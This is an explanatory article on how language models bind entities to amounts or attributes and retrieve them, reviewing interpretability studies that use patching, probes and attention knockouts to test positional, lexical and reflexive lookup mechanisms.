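# How language models confuse entities when many names or similar amounts must be tracked

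## What it means to bind an amount to an entity and retrieve it

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, an ability it acquires by training on a very large body of writing. Many of the texts people give it mention several people or things at once, each with its own properties, and a correct answer depends on keeping the properties with their owners. Researchers call the link that a model forms between an entity and something the text says of it a binding. School word problems are full of them:

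*Ana has 31 apples, Ben has 25, Cal has 47 and Dee has 18. How many more apples does Cal have than Ben?*

The calculation is 47 − 25, which gives 22. Before subtracting, the model has to link each of the four amounts to its owner, then retrieve the right two when it reaches the question. A model that subtracts correctly still gets this problem wrong if it uses Dee's 18 instead of Ben's 25.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) define the task generally in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* A text pairs *n* entities with *n* attributes, and when a question names one entity, the model should give high probability to that entity's attribute. They contrast this with recalling a fact. A model can name the capital of France from its weights, the numbers fixed during training. But Ben has 25 apples only in this one text, so the model has to represent the link in the temporary values it computes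 while processing the text.

The names for the parts of such a text come from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025). An entity group is the set of items that one clause binds together, such as "Ben" and "25". The query entity is the item named in the question, and the target entity is the item in the same group that answers it. If the question is how many apples Ben has, "Ben" is the query entity and "25" is the target. If the question is who has 25 apples, the roles swap. The load, written as *n* or *K* in the papers, is the number of entity groups in the text, which is four in the apple problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used only distinct items in their lists, so their results do not directly cover two people who own the same amount.

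Interference occurs when other material in the text makes a model less accurate at retrieving a binding. That material is usually other bindings, but unrelated text can also interfere. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list of entity-task pairs, then unrelated filler, then a question about one entity. Even with only one pair, and so no other pair to confuse it with, 256 tokens of filler (a token is a word or part of one) reduced the accuracy of 12 small models by a median of 0.137. The losses ranged from 0.016 to 0.538.

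### Binding errors and other errors

A binding error is an answer that uses a value belonging to another entity in the same text. The apple problem can go wrong in other ways too, and the working shows the difference:

| What goes wrong | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47 − 25 | 22 |
| Binding error: Dee's amount stands in for Ben's | 47 − 18 | 29 |
| Arithmetic slip | 47 − 25 | 32 |
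| Wrong plan | 47 + 25 | 72 |
| Invented number | 47 − 12 | 35 |

*Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between binding errors and invented answers for models that answer questions about pictures. It counts a wrong answer as misbinding if the answer is true of another object of the same class, and as hallucination if no object in the group has that attribute.

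Studies of word problems use categories that fit less well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, list nine types of error, including the "context value error", in which the attributes of a named entity disagree with the text. Giving Ben 18 apples would count, and so would giving him 12. *Logic Contrastive Reasoning with Lightweight Large Language Model for Math Word Problems* (2024) illustrates its "comprehension error" with a model that works out Zachary's exercises when the question asks about David's. This is a binding error by the definition above, because the output uses another person's values. But the model may have linked each person to the right amount and processed the question incorrectly. Other bookkeeping failures involve no wrong owner. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes models that write out a correct list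 of terms to add and then count one twice or leave one out.

The final answer alone is a poor guide to whether a model bound and retrieved the amounts correctly. An answer of 29 could come from calculating 47 − 18 correctly or 47 − 25 incorrectly. Some binding errors don't change the answer. If the question asks how many apples Ben and Cal have together, a model that swaps their amounts still gets 72. Many wrong answers also have nothing to do with binding. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) scored how well models set up a problem separately from how well they calculated the answer, using GSM8K and SVAMP, two widely used collections of word problems. When Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models had to answer without writing out steps, calculation limited their performance far more than setup did.

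Experiments on binding therefore mostly drop the arithmetic and ask for a single value, which also gives a clean baseline. If a model can identify the *n* different amounts in a list but not which entity each belongs to, and picks among them at random, it is right one time in *n*. *Legible Failures* (2026) uses this baseline, 0.125, for lists of eight pairs, although the model could choose from a pool of 25 words, where blind guessing would score only 0.04. The stricter baseline is sensible because a model can reach 0.125 without any binding.

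Even a single wrong value does not reveal whether the link was missing or the search for it failed. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why with a simple model of recall. Let *s* be the probability that the system retains the value, *a* the probability that it reaches a value it has retained, and *b* the probability that a blind guess is right. Then

accuracy = *b* + (1 − *b*) · *s* · *a*.

The score depends on *s* and *a* only through their product. With *b* at 0.04, a system scores 0.52 if it retains half its bindings and reaches all of those, or if it retains every binding and reaches half. Ravulapalli and Chadha argue that accuracy, however carefully measured, cannot distinguish these two cases, but that evidence from inside the model might. They do not claim that language models work in these two stages.

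### Where a transformer can hold a binding

Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens. For simplicity, binding experiments often use names and values that are one token each. For every token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called the activation vector, and updates it through a series of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the vector as a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds its output to, so information can persist from early layers to late ones. Part of each layer works on every token separately. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens by giving each earlier token a weight and mixing in their contents in proportion to those weights.

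Attention in these models runs only backwards, so in "Ben has 25", the vector at "25" can draw on "Ben", but the vector at "Ben" cannot draw on "25". The vector at "Ben" would be the same if the text continued "has 26". Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the name is still useful. Its vector can contain an address, a mark that a later token also carries, which lets the model match the two. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarize earlier studies as finding that models collect information about a whole group at its last item, which in the apple problem would be the amount.

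A transformer predicts the next token from the vector at the last token of the prompt, so attention has to carry whatever the model retrieves from the list to that position. In gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with about 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the information the model uses for retrieval builds up at the last token in layers 16 to 18.

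This design has no dedicated place for owners and their amounts, so a network has to learn binding in training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch, some of them on a task that pairs entities with attributes. The variety of the training data determined whether a binding mechanism emerged, and the architecture had no effect.

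### Patching: changing one vector and watching the answer

Researchers use activation patching to find out what a vector does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the technique as overwriting some activations during one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. It is also called interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

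In Feng and Steinhardt's example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. Suppose a second text says that Carol lives in the capital of Peru and Dan lives in the capital of Japan. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the text about Alice and Bob and save the vectors at every token.
2. Do the same for the text about Carol and Dan.
3. In the saved vectors of the Alice text, replace those at "France" with those from "Peru", and hold all the others fixed.
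4. Ask where Alice lives, and where Bob lives, and see what the model answers from the altered set.

Feng and Steinhardt expected that replacing the vectors at "France" with those from the Carol text would change some of the model's answers but not all of them, and it did. Unchanged answers would have suggested that these vectors play no part in the task, while a full switch to the Carol text's answers would have meant that they held everything. In a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model with two pairs, the answer about the first person changed to the substituted attribute (Lima, in this example), and the answer about the second person stayed the same. So the vectors at the country carry both the country and something that ties it to the first person. When they replaced the first person and the first country together, a question about the original first person produced a roughly even spread over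 the possible answers, as expected if no vector for that person remained to match.

Patching the last token can separate different kinds of lookup. For example, the original text might be "Alice has 12 pens, Bob has 30 pens. How many pens does Alice have?" and the other text "Bob has 45 pens, Alice has 70 pens. How many pens does Alice have?" Patching copies the last token's vector from the Bob-first text into the run on the original. The model should then output 30 if the vector carries "the second group", 70 if it carries a finished answer, and 12 if it carries "Alice". But the model also outputs 12 when patching has no effect, so two people are too few for a clean test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged longer lists so that each kind of lookup would lead to a different item and none would lead to the original answer.

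A changed answer is good evidence that the model uses what the vector carries, but it does not show that this is the only route. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because redundant copies of the information or other pathways may preserve the behaviour. Barez and colleagues raise this caution about a closely related test. Patching also requires access to a model's activations, so the internal evidence on binding comes mostly from open models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine of these, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, using questions about artificial lists. Extending the results to full word problems or to the larger commercial systems is an inference.

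### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. They could collect the vectors at the amounts in thousands of texts like the apple problem and train a probe to predict the owner of each amount. If it does well on new texts, those vectors contain information about the owner.

The model may not use the information that a probe finds. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues put it, and no later layer uses it. A very flexible probe can also learn to compute the property from other cues. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does almost as well, the original result is weak evidence that the model itself represents the property.

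A failed probe is also hard to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats it as poor evidence that the information is absent. Because attention runs only backwards, a probe that looks for "25" in the vector at "Ben" should fail when the amount comes after the name, even if the model needs that vector to find Ben's amount.

Probes are still useful for choosing what to patch. A researcher can isolate the part of a vector that the probe reads, copy only that part into a run on another text, and check whether the answer changes to match. This test can help resolve the ambiguity in the recall formula. Suppose a model answers that Ben has 18 apples, a probe reads the correct owner at "25", and patching confirms that the model normally relies on what the probe reads. Then the model probably stored the link but failed to retrieve it.

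### Three accounts of the errors

Researchers have proposed three accounts of how retrieval works and why it fails. In the first, the model converts the query entity into a position in the list, such as "the second group", and retrieves the amount at that position. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that activations encode the order of the entities and that this information causally affects binding. If models retrieve amounts this way, errors should occur where the position is encoded imprecisely, and the wrong amount should tend to come from a neighbouring group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue instead that the model combines position with two other signals, the query entity itself and a pointer to the target, so the type of error depends on which signals are weak at that point in the list. The third account attributes errors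 to a limit on how many bindings the model can hold at once. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe recall as collapsing past some number of simultaneous bindings, and they measure where this happens but don't establish what inside the model causes it. A capacity limit alone doesn't predict which wrong amount the model will retrieve, and it could exist under either of the other two accounts.

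## The view that models find an entity by its place in the list

On the first account, a model uses the name in a question only to find a place in the list, such as "second". The subject of the list doesn't matter, so the same "second" would lead to Ben's amount, the contents of the second box or the second person's city. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this reliance on ordering, independent of content, as a common finding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it the prevailing view, though they dispute that it is the only mechanism.

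### Binding ID vectors

The view grew out of the experiments on Alice and Bob, which showed that the vectors at a country carry the country plus something that ties it to a person. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that this something is an abstract tag, which they named a binding ID. The model gives one tag to both members of the first pair and a different tag to both members of the second. To answer a question, it looks for the attribute whose tag matches that of the person named. They also proposed that the model attaches the tag by simple addition:

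vector at the *k*-th attribute = part for the attribute itself + part for tag *k*,

and likewise for entities. If that is right, subtraction can isolate the tags. Feng and Steinhardt took the vectors at the second attribute, subtracted those at the first, and averaged over 500 samples. The particular countries average out, which leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should exchange the tags and leave the countries alone.

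They tried this in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model with two pairs, and scored the answers against the original text:

| Change to the vectors | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the attributes' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the entities' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

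Swapping the tags on one side made the model almost always give the other person's city. When the tags were swapped on both sides, they matched again and the model returned to its original answers. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depends on the vectors' specific direction.

The tags also work outside the task they come from. In capital-city text with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt erased the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then put in differences measured on other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the text's own tags, 0.87 with tags from sentences that name all the people before any of the countries ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively"), and 0.80 with tags from sentences about favourite foods. So two items can share a tag without sitting next to each other. In the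 "respectively" sentence, Bob and Thailand each come second in their own list.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the exchanges worked better in larger models. But on a multiple-choice task, a 13-billion-parameter model stored each option and its letter together at the end of the option's line, with no abstract tag.

### Order in the list and position in the text

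An entity's place in the list is different from its position in the text. If the apple problem began with a long sentence about the weather, every token after that sentence would move, but Ben would still be second in the list.

The models that Feng and Steinhardt studied represent token position with rotary position embeddings, which adjust how attention compares two tokens according to the distance between them. Because this adjustment happens during the comparison, an experimenter can change a saved vector's apparent position without altering the vector. Feng and Steinhardt used this to move the two names past each other until they had swapped positions. If the models bound names to attributes by token position, the answers should have reversed, but they hardly changed. Moving the attributes had a small, gradual effect, raising the probability of whichever attribute came later, regardless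 of its owner. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it in their accuracy scores.

These tests show that the tag moves with the vector, but they don't settle what the tag encodes. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the tags by averaging over all first pairs and all second pairs, so their estimates would look the same whether the tag was an arbitrary label or a marker for "second".

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui looked for list order in a model's internal vectors. Their texts list seven boxes and what each holds. In one example, coffee is in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and the text ends with "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box label in the final phrase of each text and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the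 middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction tracked the box's place in the list. They call the information it carries the ordering ID.

To test whether the model uses this direction, they pushed the vector of the first box along it:

*x*\* = *x* + α*B*ᵀ(*Bx* + β*v*)

Here *x* is the vector at layer 8, *B* projects it onto the ordering directions, *B*ᵀ maps the result back, *v* is the size of a step, β is the number of steps and α sets the strength. One step changed the answer from coffee to stone, and two steps changed it to map. Across whole datasets, three steps made the contents of the fourth box the most common answer. The team reports the same kind of encoding in four other models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters.

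They also separated order from token position. Opening phrases such as "I will find out that" shift every later token, but the value along the ordering direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the phrase. In a second test, they padded the lists with a repeated clause so that boxes at different places in the list fell on the same token position, and the direction still tracked the order.

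The steps sometimes missed. In the coffee example, the third step produced "map" again, although the fourth box held a coat. The paper prints three worked examples with six steps each, and 15 of the 18 steps gave the expected answer. The other three gave an answer from a neighbouring box. These examples are illustrations, so 15 in 18 is not a success rate. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui explain that each place occupies a range along the direction, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. In a related result, Feng and Steinhardt set two tags close together in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs.

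The mistakes resemble the binding errors that the positional view predicts, but in both experiments the researchers caused them by displacing the vectors. The results show what would happen if a model encoded an entity's position imprecisely, but it remains unclear whether models' ordinary errors arise that way.

The direction encodes order even when the text does not bind objects to boxes. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui rewrote their texts so that nothing was in any box ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"), and the order of objects and boxes still matched almost as closely as before. A model that relied on this direction alone would connect Ben with 25 only because both come second.

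### The attention heads that carry the place

Each attention layer contains several heads, units that weight and move information separately. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found 72 heads that were enough for Llama-7B to answer the seven-box question. With every other head fixed at its average output, the model kept its original accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.14 for guessing among the seven objects.

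Four groups of attention heads work in sequence. The first gathers information about the box label's clause at an earlier mention of the label. The second picks up this information at the label in the question, and the third passes it to the last token. The fourth uses it to attend to the right object and copy it into the answer.

To find out what the attention heads in the middle of the chain encode, Prakash and colleagues patched head outputs from one text into the model's run on another. In a shortened example, the original text puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. The other text has different objects and labels, and asks about its third box. If the patched heads encode a box's position in the list, the model should now answer "cross", the third object in the original. About 70% of the heads in the two middle groups encoded position, while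 the heads at the end of the chain encoded the object itself.

Two further versions of the model had extra training on synthetic arithmetic expressions that contained no boxes. Both reached an accuracy of 0.82 on the box task. The original 72 heads still accounted for most of this accuracy, scoring 0.72 and 0.73 by themselves. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the final group of heads from the arithmetic-trained models into plain Llama-7B, plain Llama-7B matched their accuracy. The arithmetic training had improved a lookup that the model already performed, so a higher score on word problems after such training need not come from better calculation alone.

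### Lookbacks

The most complete account of the steps comes from Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Their stories have two characters. Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. According to their account, the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second, then proceeds as follows:

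1. It copies the marks of the character and the container to the token of the drink, where they act as an address. Beside the address sits the drink's own mark, the payload.
2. When the question names Carla and her container, the model copies their marks to the last token, where they act as a pointer.
3. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings back the payload, "second drink".
4. That mark becomes a pointer in turn, and attention uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

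Prakash and colleagues call each match-and-fetch a lookback. They suggest that training would produce lookbacks because a model processes a story with no information about which question will follow, which makes it useful to store addresses next to anything that might matter later.

The account predicts that copying the last token's vector from one story into another will have different effects at different layers. The researchers tested this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct with a second story that reverses the order, so that Carla comes first, and gives her tea instead of coffee. When they copied the vector from this story into the original between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original but the wrong answer to both stories. Beyond layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. The vector therefore encodes "the first drink" in the earlier range and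 the drink itself only in later layers. If it had encoded "Carla" in the earlier range, the answer would have remained "coffee". This is the cleanest evidence for the positional mechanism. The researchers also analysed Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, the latter far larger than most models in this research.

### Networks that learn the tag from scratch

All of these models were already trained. Li and Webb studied which training conditions produce binding IDs, using sequences with two pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". At the query token, they subtracted the average vector for questions about the first pair and added the average vector for questions about the second, or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network then gives the other pair's attribute. It reached 100% both in a 12-layer transformer and in a network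 with no attention, on entities that had not been used to estimate the vectors.

Less varied training data weakened the effect. The flip rate was 44% when each training token served only as an entity or only as an attribute and the test reversed these roles. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens.

A patching test in the transformer links the tag to an entity's place in the list. The test used two texts with the same question and the same pairs in opposite order, so the right answer was the same in both. But copying the output of certain attention heads from one text's run to the other's pushed the model toward the wrong pair's attribute, as expected if those heads carry position. The effect stood out in two first-layer heads.

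Li and Webb also show why correct answers alone are weak evidence for the mechanism. Their main task is to continue patterns such as A-B-A. Networks trained on the most biased data had learned a shortcut, yet they answered ordinary test items almost perfectly, with a flip rate near zero.

### Limits of this evidence

The studies differ in more than their models:

| Study | Models | Entity groups | Where the answer stands in its group |
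|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | LLaMA and Pythia families, mainly a 30-billion-parameter model | 2, sometimes 3 | Mostly last |
| Prakash and colleagues, box circuit | Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions | 7 | First |
| *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* | Five models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters | 7 | First |
| Prakash and colleagues, lookbacks | 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters | 2 | Last |
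| Li and Webb | Small networks trained from scratch | 2 | Last |

The positional account fits best in experiments with lists of two or three groups. A list of two has no middle, and its second group is also its last. These experiments therefore cannot show how precisely a model encodes a position in a longer list, such as the fifth group of nine.

Most of the close fits also come from questions that ask for the last item in a group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that Feng and Steinhardt tested only such questions. That is true of the main experiments, but one task gives the text "The square is green" and asks which shape is green, and some of the three-part sentences ask for the name at the start. A model may need a different mechanism to answer who has 25 apples, because the vector at "Ben" cannot hold an address copied from "25", which comes later in the text.

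Position explains the models' behaviour less well when there are seven groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it as a poor predictor on its own in both seven-box studies. The perfect score of the 72 heads in Llama-7B is consistent with this, because the score measures whether those heads reproduce the model's accuracy, which they could do using other information as well as position. The longer list may not be the only cause of the weaker fit, since the seven-box studies also used smaller models than the lookback study and asked for the first item.

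None of these experiments was designed to explain mistakes. The lookback study used only stories that the model answered correctly. Llama-7B got about a third of the box questions wrong, and the analysis of its attention heads does not show which wrong box it chose or why. A harder test needs longer lists in which place and name point to different answers. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran such a test with 20 groups, place alone controlled the answer only near the beginning and end of the list.

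## The view that models combine three kinds of lookup

Models also correctly answer questions about the middle of a long list, even though position alone does not control their answers there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that this is because a model runs three lookups in parallel. The positional mechanism retrieves the target by its place in the list, such as "the second group". The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the query entity, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that comes from the target entity and leads back to it. In ordinary text all three lead to the same group, so we can't tell from a correct answer which of them produced it.

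### How each lookup works

Positional lookup works as the lookback account describes. A question about Ben brings the mark "second" to the last token, and attention fetches the amount that has the same mark.

Lexical lookup uses the name instead of the mark. For "How many apples does Ben have?" it has three steps:

1. As the model processes the list, attention copies information about "Ben" forward into the vector at "25".
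2. In the question, attention copies "Ben" to the last token.
3. Attention at the last token finds the amount whose vector contains "Ben" and brings back 25.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this perhaps the most intuitive solution. It fails when the question is "Who has 25 apples?" because the target, "Ben", comes before the query entity, "25", and the vector for "Ben" cannot contain information from later tokens.

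The reflexive mechanism gets around this with a pointer:

1. The vector at "Ben" contains information that picks out that very token. This is the pointer.
2. At "25" in the list, attention copies the pointer from "Ben".
3. At "25" in the question, attention finds the earlier "25" and copies the pointer from there.
4. The pointer moves on to the last token, where attention uses it to find "Ben" in the list and fetch the name.

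Backward-only attention rules out the lexical route for this question, but it doesn't prove that models use pointers. A model could instead copy the word "Ben" into the vector at "25" and later pass it on as the answer, so a separate test is needed to tell the two apart.

### One patch, four possible foods

The main experiment sets the three mechanisms against each other. It uses two texts about the same four people and the same four things they love, in different combinations:

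| Place | Original text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copy the last token's vector from a run on the other text into a run on the original. They do this at a layer where the model has gathered what it needs for the lookup but hasn't yet retrieved anything. The original list is unchanged, but the information guiding the lookup now comes from a question about Ann in the other text, where she comes second and loves pie.

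| What the model uses from the copied vector | Where this leads in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The place "second" | Joe's group | jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ann's group | ale |
| The pointer to "pie" | The word "pie", in Pete's group | pie |
| Nothing | Tim's group, as before | tea |

A single patch therefore gives a different food for each mechanism, and the model answers "tea" only if the patch has no effect. The reflexive answer does not depend on Pete, because the pointer leads to "pie" wherever that word appears in the original list.

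With longer lists, Gur-Arieh and colleagues could make each mechanism point to any group. They used lists of 3 to 20 groups in ten tasks, about subjects such as musicians and their instruments, chemists and their glassware, and objects in boxes. In nine of the tasks, each group has three items, and the question names two and asks for the third ("What music did Mary play on the guitar?"). The box task has two items per group.

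The nine models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). All nine were tested on the box and music tasks, but only the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen were tested on all ten tasks. None of the tasks pairs a person with a number, so applying the results to Ben and his 25 apples is an inference, though the sentences have the same structure.

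### Which mechanism wins, and where

In gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups, the answer followed the positional mechanism almost exclusively when the copied place was at the beginning or end of the list. For places in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms took over much of the rest, and which of the two did so depended on where the target stood in its group:

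- With the target first in its group, the reflexive mechanism took over.
- With the target last, it was mainly the lexical mechanism.
- With the target in the middle of three items, both contributed.

This is the pattern that backward-only attention would lead one to expect.

Some answers matched none of the mechanisms exactly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these "mixed" and found that they became rarer with distance from the copied place. If the patch carried "the tenth group", for instance, the answer might come from the ninth or the twelfth. They take this to mean that the positional signal is still present in the middle of the list but is spread over several neighbouring groups.

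They also averaged the scores a model gives each group across many patched runs. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raised the score of a single group. The positional mechanism produced a broad hump of scores when it pointed to the middle of the list and a narrow peak when it pointed to either end.

The same broad pattern appeared in all nine models, although in the Qwen family the positional mechanism became more effective as the models got larger. The results also changed little when the researchers wrote 12 ways of phrasing a group for the box and music tasks, such as "is stored in" and "ended up in", and mixed them at random within a list. These are still lists of short statements, which are much less varied than the sentences of a word problem.

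For the two apple questions, this view suggests that a model would answer "How many has Ben?" using position and the lexical mechanism, because the answer is the last item in its group. It would answer "Who has 25?" using position and the reflexive mechanism, because the answer is the first item. In a list of four, position might be enough for either question. If Ben came tenth in a list of 20, the model would depend much more on the name for the first question and on the pointer for the second.

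### Separating the pointer from the answer

In the test with four foods, an output of "pie" is ambiguous. The model could produce it by following a pointer to "pie". But "pie" is also the correct answer to the question in the other text, so the copied vector may already contain the word, and the model could then output it without following a pointer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the ambiguity by changing the other text so that its answer did not occur in the original. Their example keeps the original list above but asks about Ann, who loves cod in the other text. A vector that contained the finished answer should make the model output "cod", whereas looking up a pointer to "cod" would fail because the original list contains only ale, jam, pie and tea.

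They reported this test for gemma-2-2b-it, on questions whose answer is the first item in a group. At the last layer before retrieval, the patch did not make the model give the absent answer. Without a usable pointer, the model fell back on the positional mechanism, which selects the group imprecisely.

When the researchers repeated the patch one layer later, after retrieval had begun, the model gave the answer even though the word wasn't in the text. So the model had not been suppressing a finished answer just because the word was absent. The change between the two layers is strong evidence for a pointer that the model has to resolve.

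A second kind of experiment, the attention knockout, supports the same conclusion. Researchers stop one token from attending to another and measure what the model can no longer do. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to the target at the last layer before retrieval, the model could not use the patched pointer. Blocking it one layer later did not stop the model from giving the patched answer.

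Knockouts also helped trace how each signal travels. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms should differ in what the model must fetch from the list before it can look up the answer. To look for Ben's amount lexically, the model needs only the word "Ben", which is already in the question. To answer "Who has 25?" with a pointer, it must first get the pointer from "25" in the list.

The results fit that difference well. For questions that rely on the pointer, the researchers blocked attention in layers 8 to 12 from the query entity in the question to the same word in the list and to the token after it, which reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions with a later target, accuracy was still 86% when they blocked attention from the query entity to the correct answer in every layer, and 90% when they blocked it to all the entities in the list. The pointer also takes effect in earlier layers. In gemma-2-2b-it,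 the vectors in the list carried usable reflexive information in layers 6 to 12, compared with layers 12 to 19 for positional and lexical information, which is consistent with an extra step of retrieval.

In both cases the information reaches the end of the prompt mainly through the query entity in the question. Accuracy fell from 98% to 37% when the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the query entity in layers 11 to 16. It fell to 6% when they also stopped the token after the query entity from attending to it, which blocked an indirect route.

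### A formula for the mixture

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula that gives each group in the list a score:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*\_pos · *N*(*i* | *P*, σ²) + *w*\_lex[*L*] · **1**{*i* = *L*} + *w*\_ref[*R*] · **1**{*i* = *R*}

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to the groups numbered *P*, *L* and *R*. The positional term is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on group *P*, so it also raises the scores of nearby groups. The symbol **1**{*i* = *L*} equals 1 for group *L* and 0 for every other group, so the lexical term raises only the score of group *L*. The reflexive term does the same for group *R*. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum over all groups.

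The spread of the bell curve, σ, varies with the place:

σ = α(*P*/*n*)² + β(*P*/*n*) + γ

Here *n* is the number of groups. With suitable values of α, β and γ, the curve can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The lexical and reflexive weights can also differ from group to group. For 20 groups, this makes 44 adjustable numbers: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight, and three numbers for the spread.

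The researchers fitted these numbers to gemma-2-2b-it on the music task. For every combination of *P*, *L* and *R* from 1 to 20, they ran 150 patches and averaged the model's probabilities over the groups. That gave 8,000 average distributions. They used 70% for fitting and split the rest equally between validation and testing. They did this separately for questions about the first, middle and last item in a group. The fitted spread was narrow at the start, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

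They measured success by how closely the formula's distribution *p* matched the model's distribution *q*:

similarity = 1 − [½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)], where *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap.

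| Version of the formula | Target first | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact place instead of a bell curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Bell curve alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact place alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
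| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula's predictions have an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's distribution, compared with 0.44 for exact position alone and 0.50 for a uniform guess. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides for a conference talk by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, gives the first two figures as "95% agreement" and 44%, but they measure how similar the distributions are, not the share of answers the formula gets right. Position alone can score below a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one group and scores low whenever the model's answer lies elsewhere, while a uniform guess always partly overlaps with the model's distribution.

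The score of 0.44 comes from a strict version of the positional account, which assumes that the model always picks exactly the group at the copied place. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui had already described each place as a range along a direction, which leaves room for near misses. A fairer comparison is the bell curve alone, which averages about 0.76. Much of the improvement over 0.44 therefore comes from letting the place be imprecise. Reaching 0.95 requires the other two mechanisms. In the table, dropping the lexical term lowers the score by 0.01 when the target comes first and by 0.19 when it comes last. Dropping the reflexive term lowers it by 0.26 when the target comes first and by 0.02 when it comes last.

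The researchers repeated the fit on a task about sports events and on qwen2.5-7b-it, and the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Position did better in the Qwen model, where the bell curve alone scored 0.77 to 0.87, though an exact place scored about the same as a uniform guess.

The formula adds its three terms, but in the model the mechanisms also affect one another. When the lexical mechanism pointed to a group near the one favoured by position, the lexical effect grew and the positional effect shrank. When it pointed near the group favoured by the reflexive mechanism, the reflexive mechanism suppressed it. The formula's high scores suggest that these interactions change the overall distribution only slightly.

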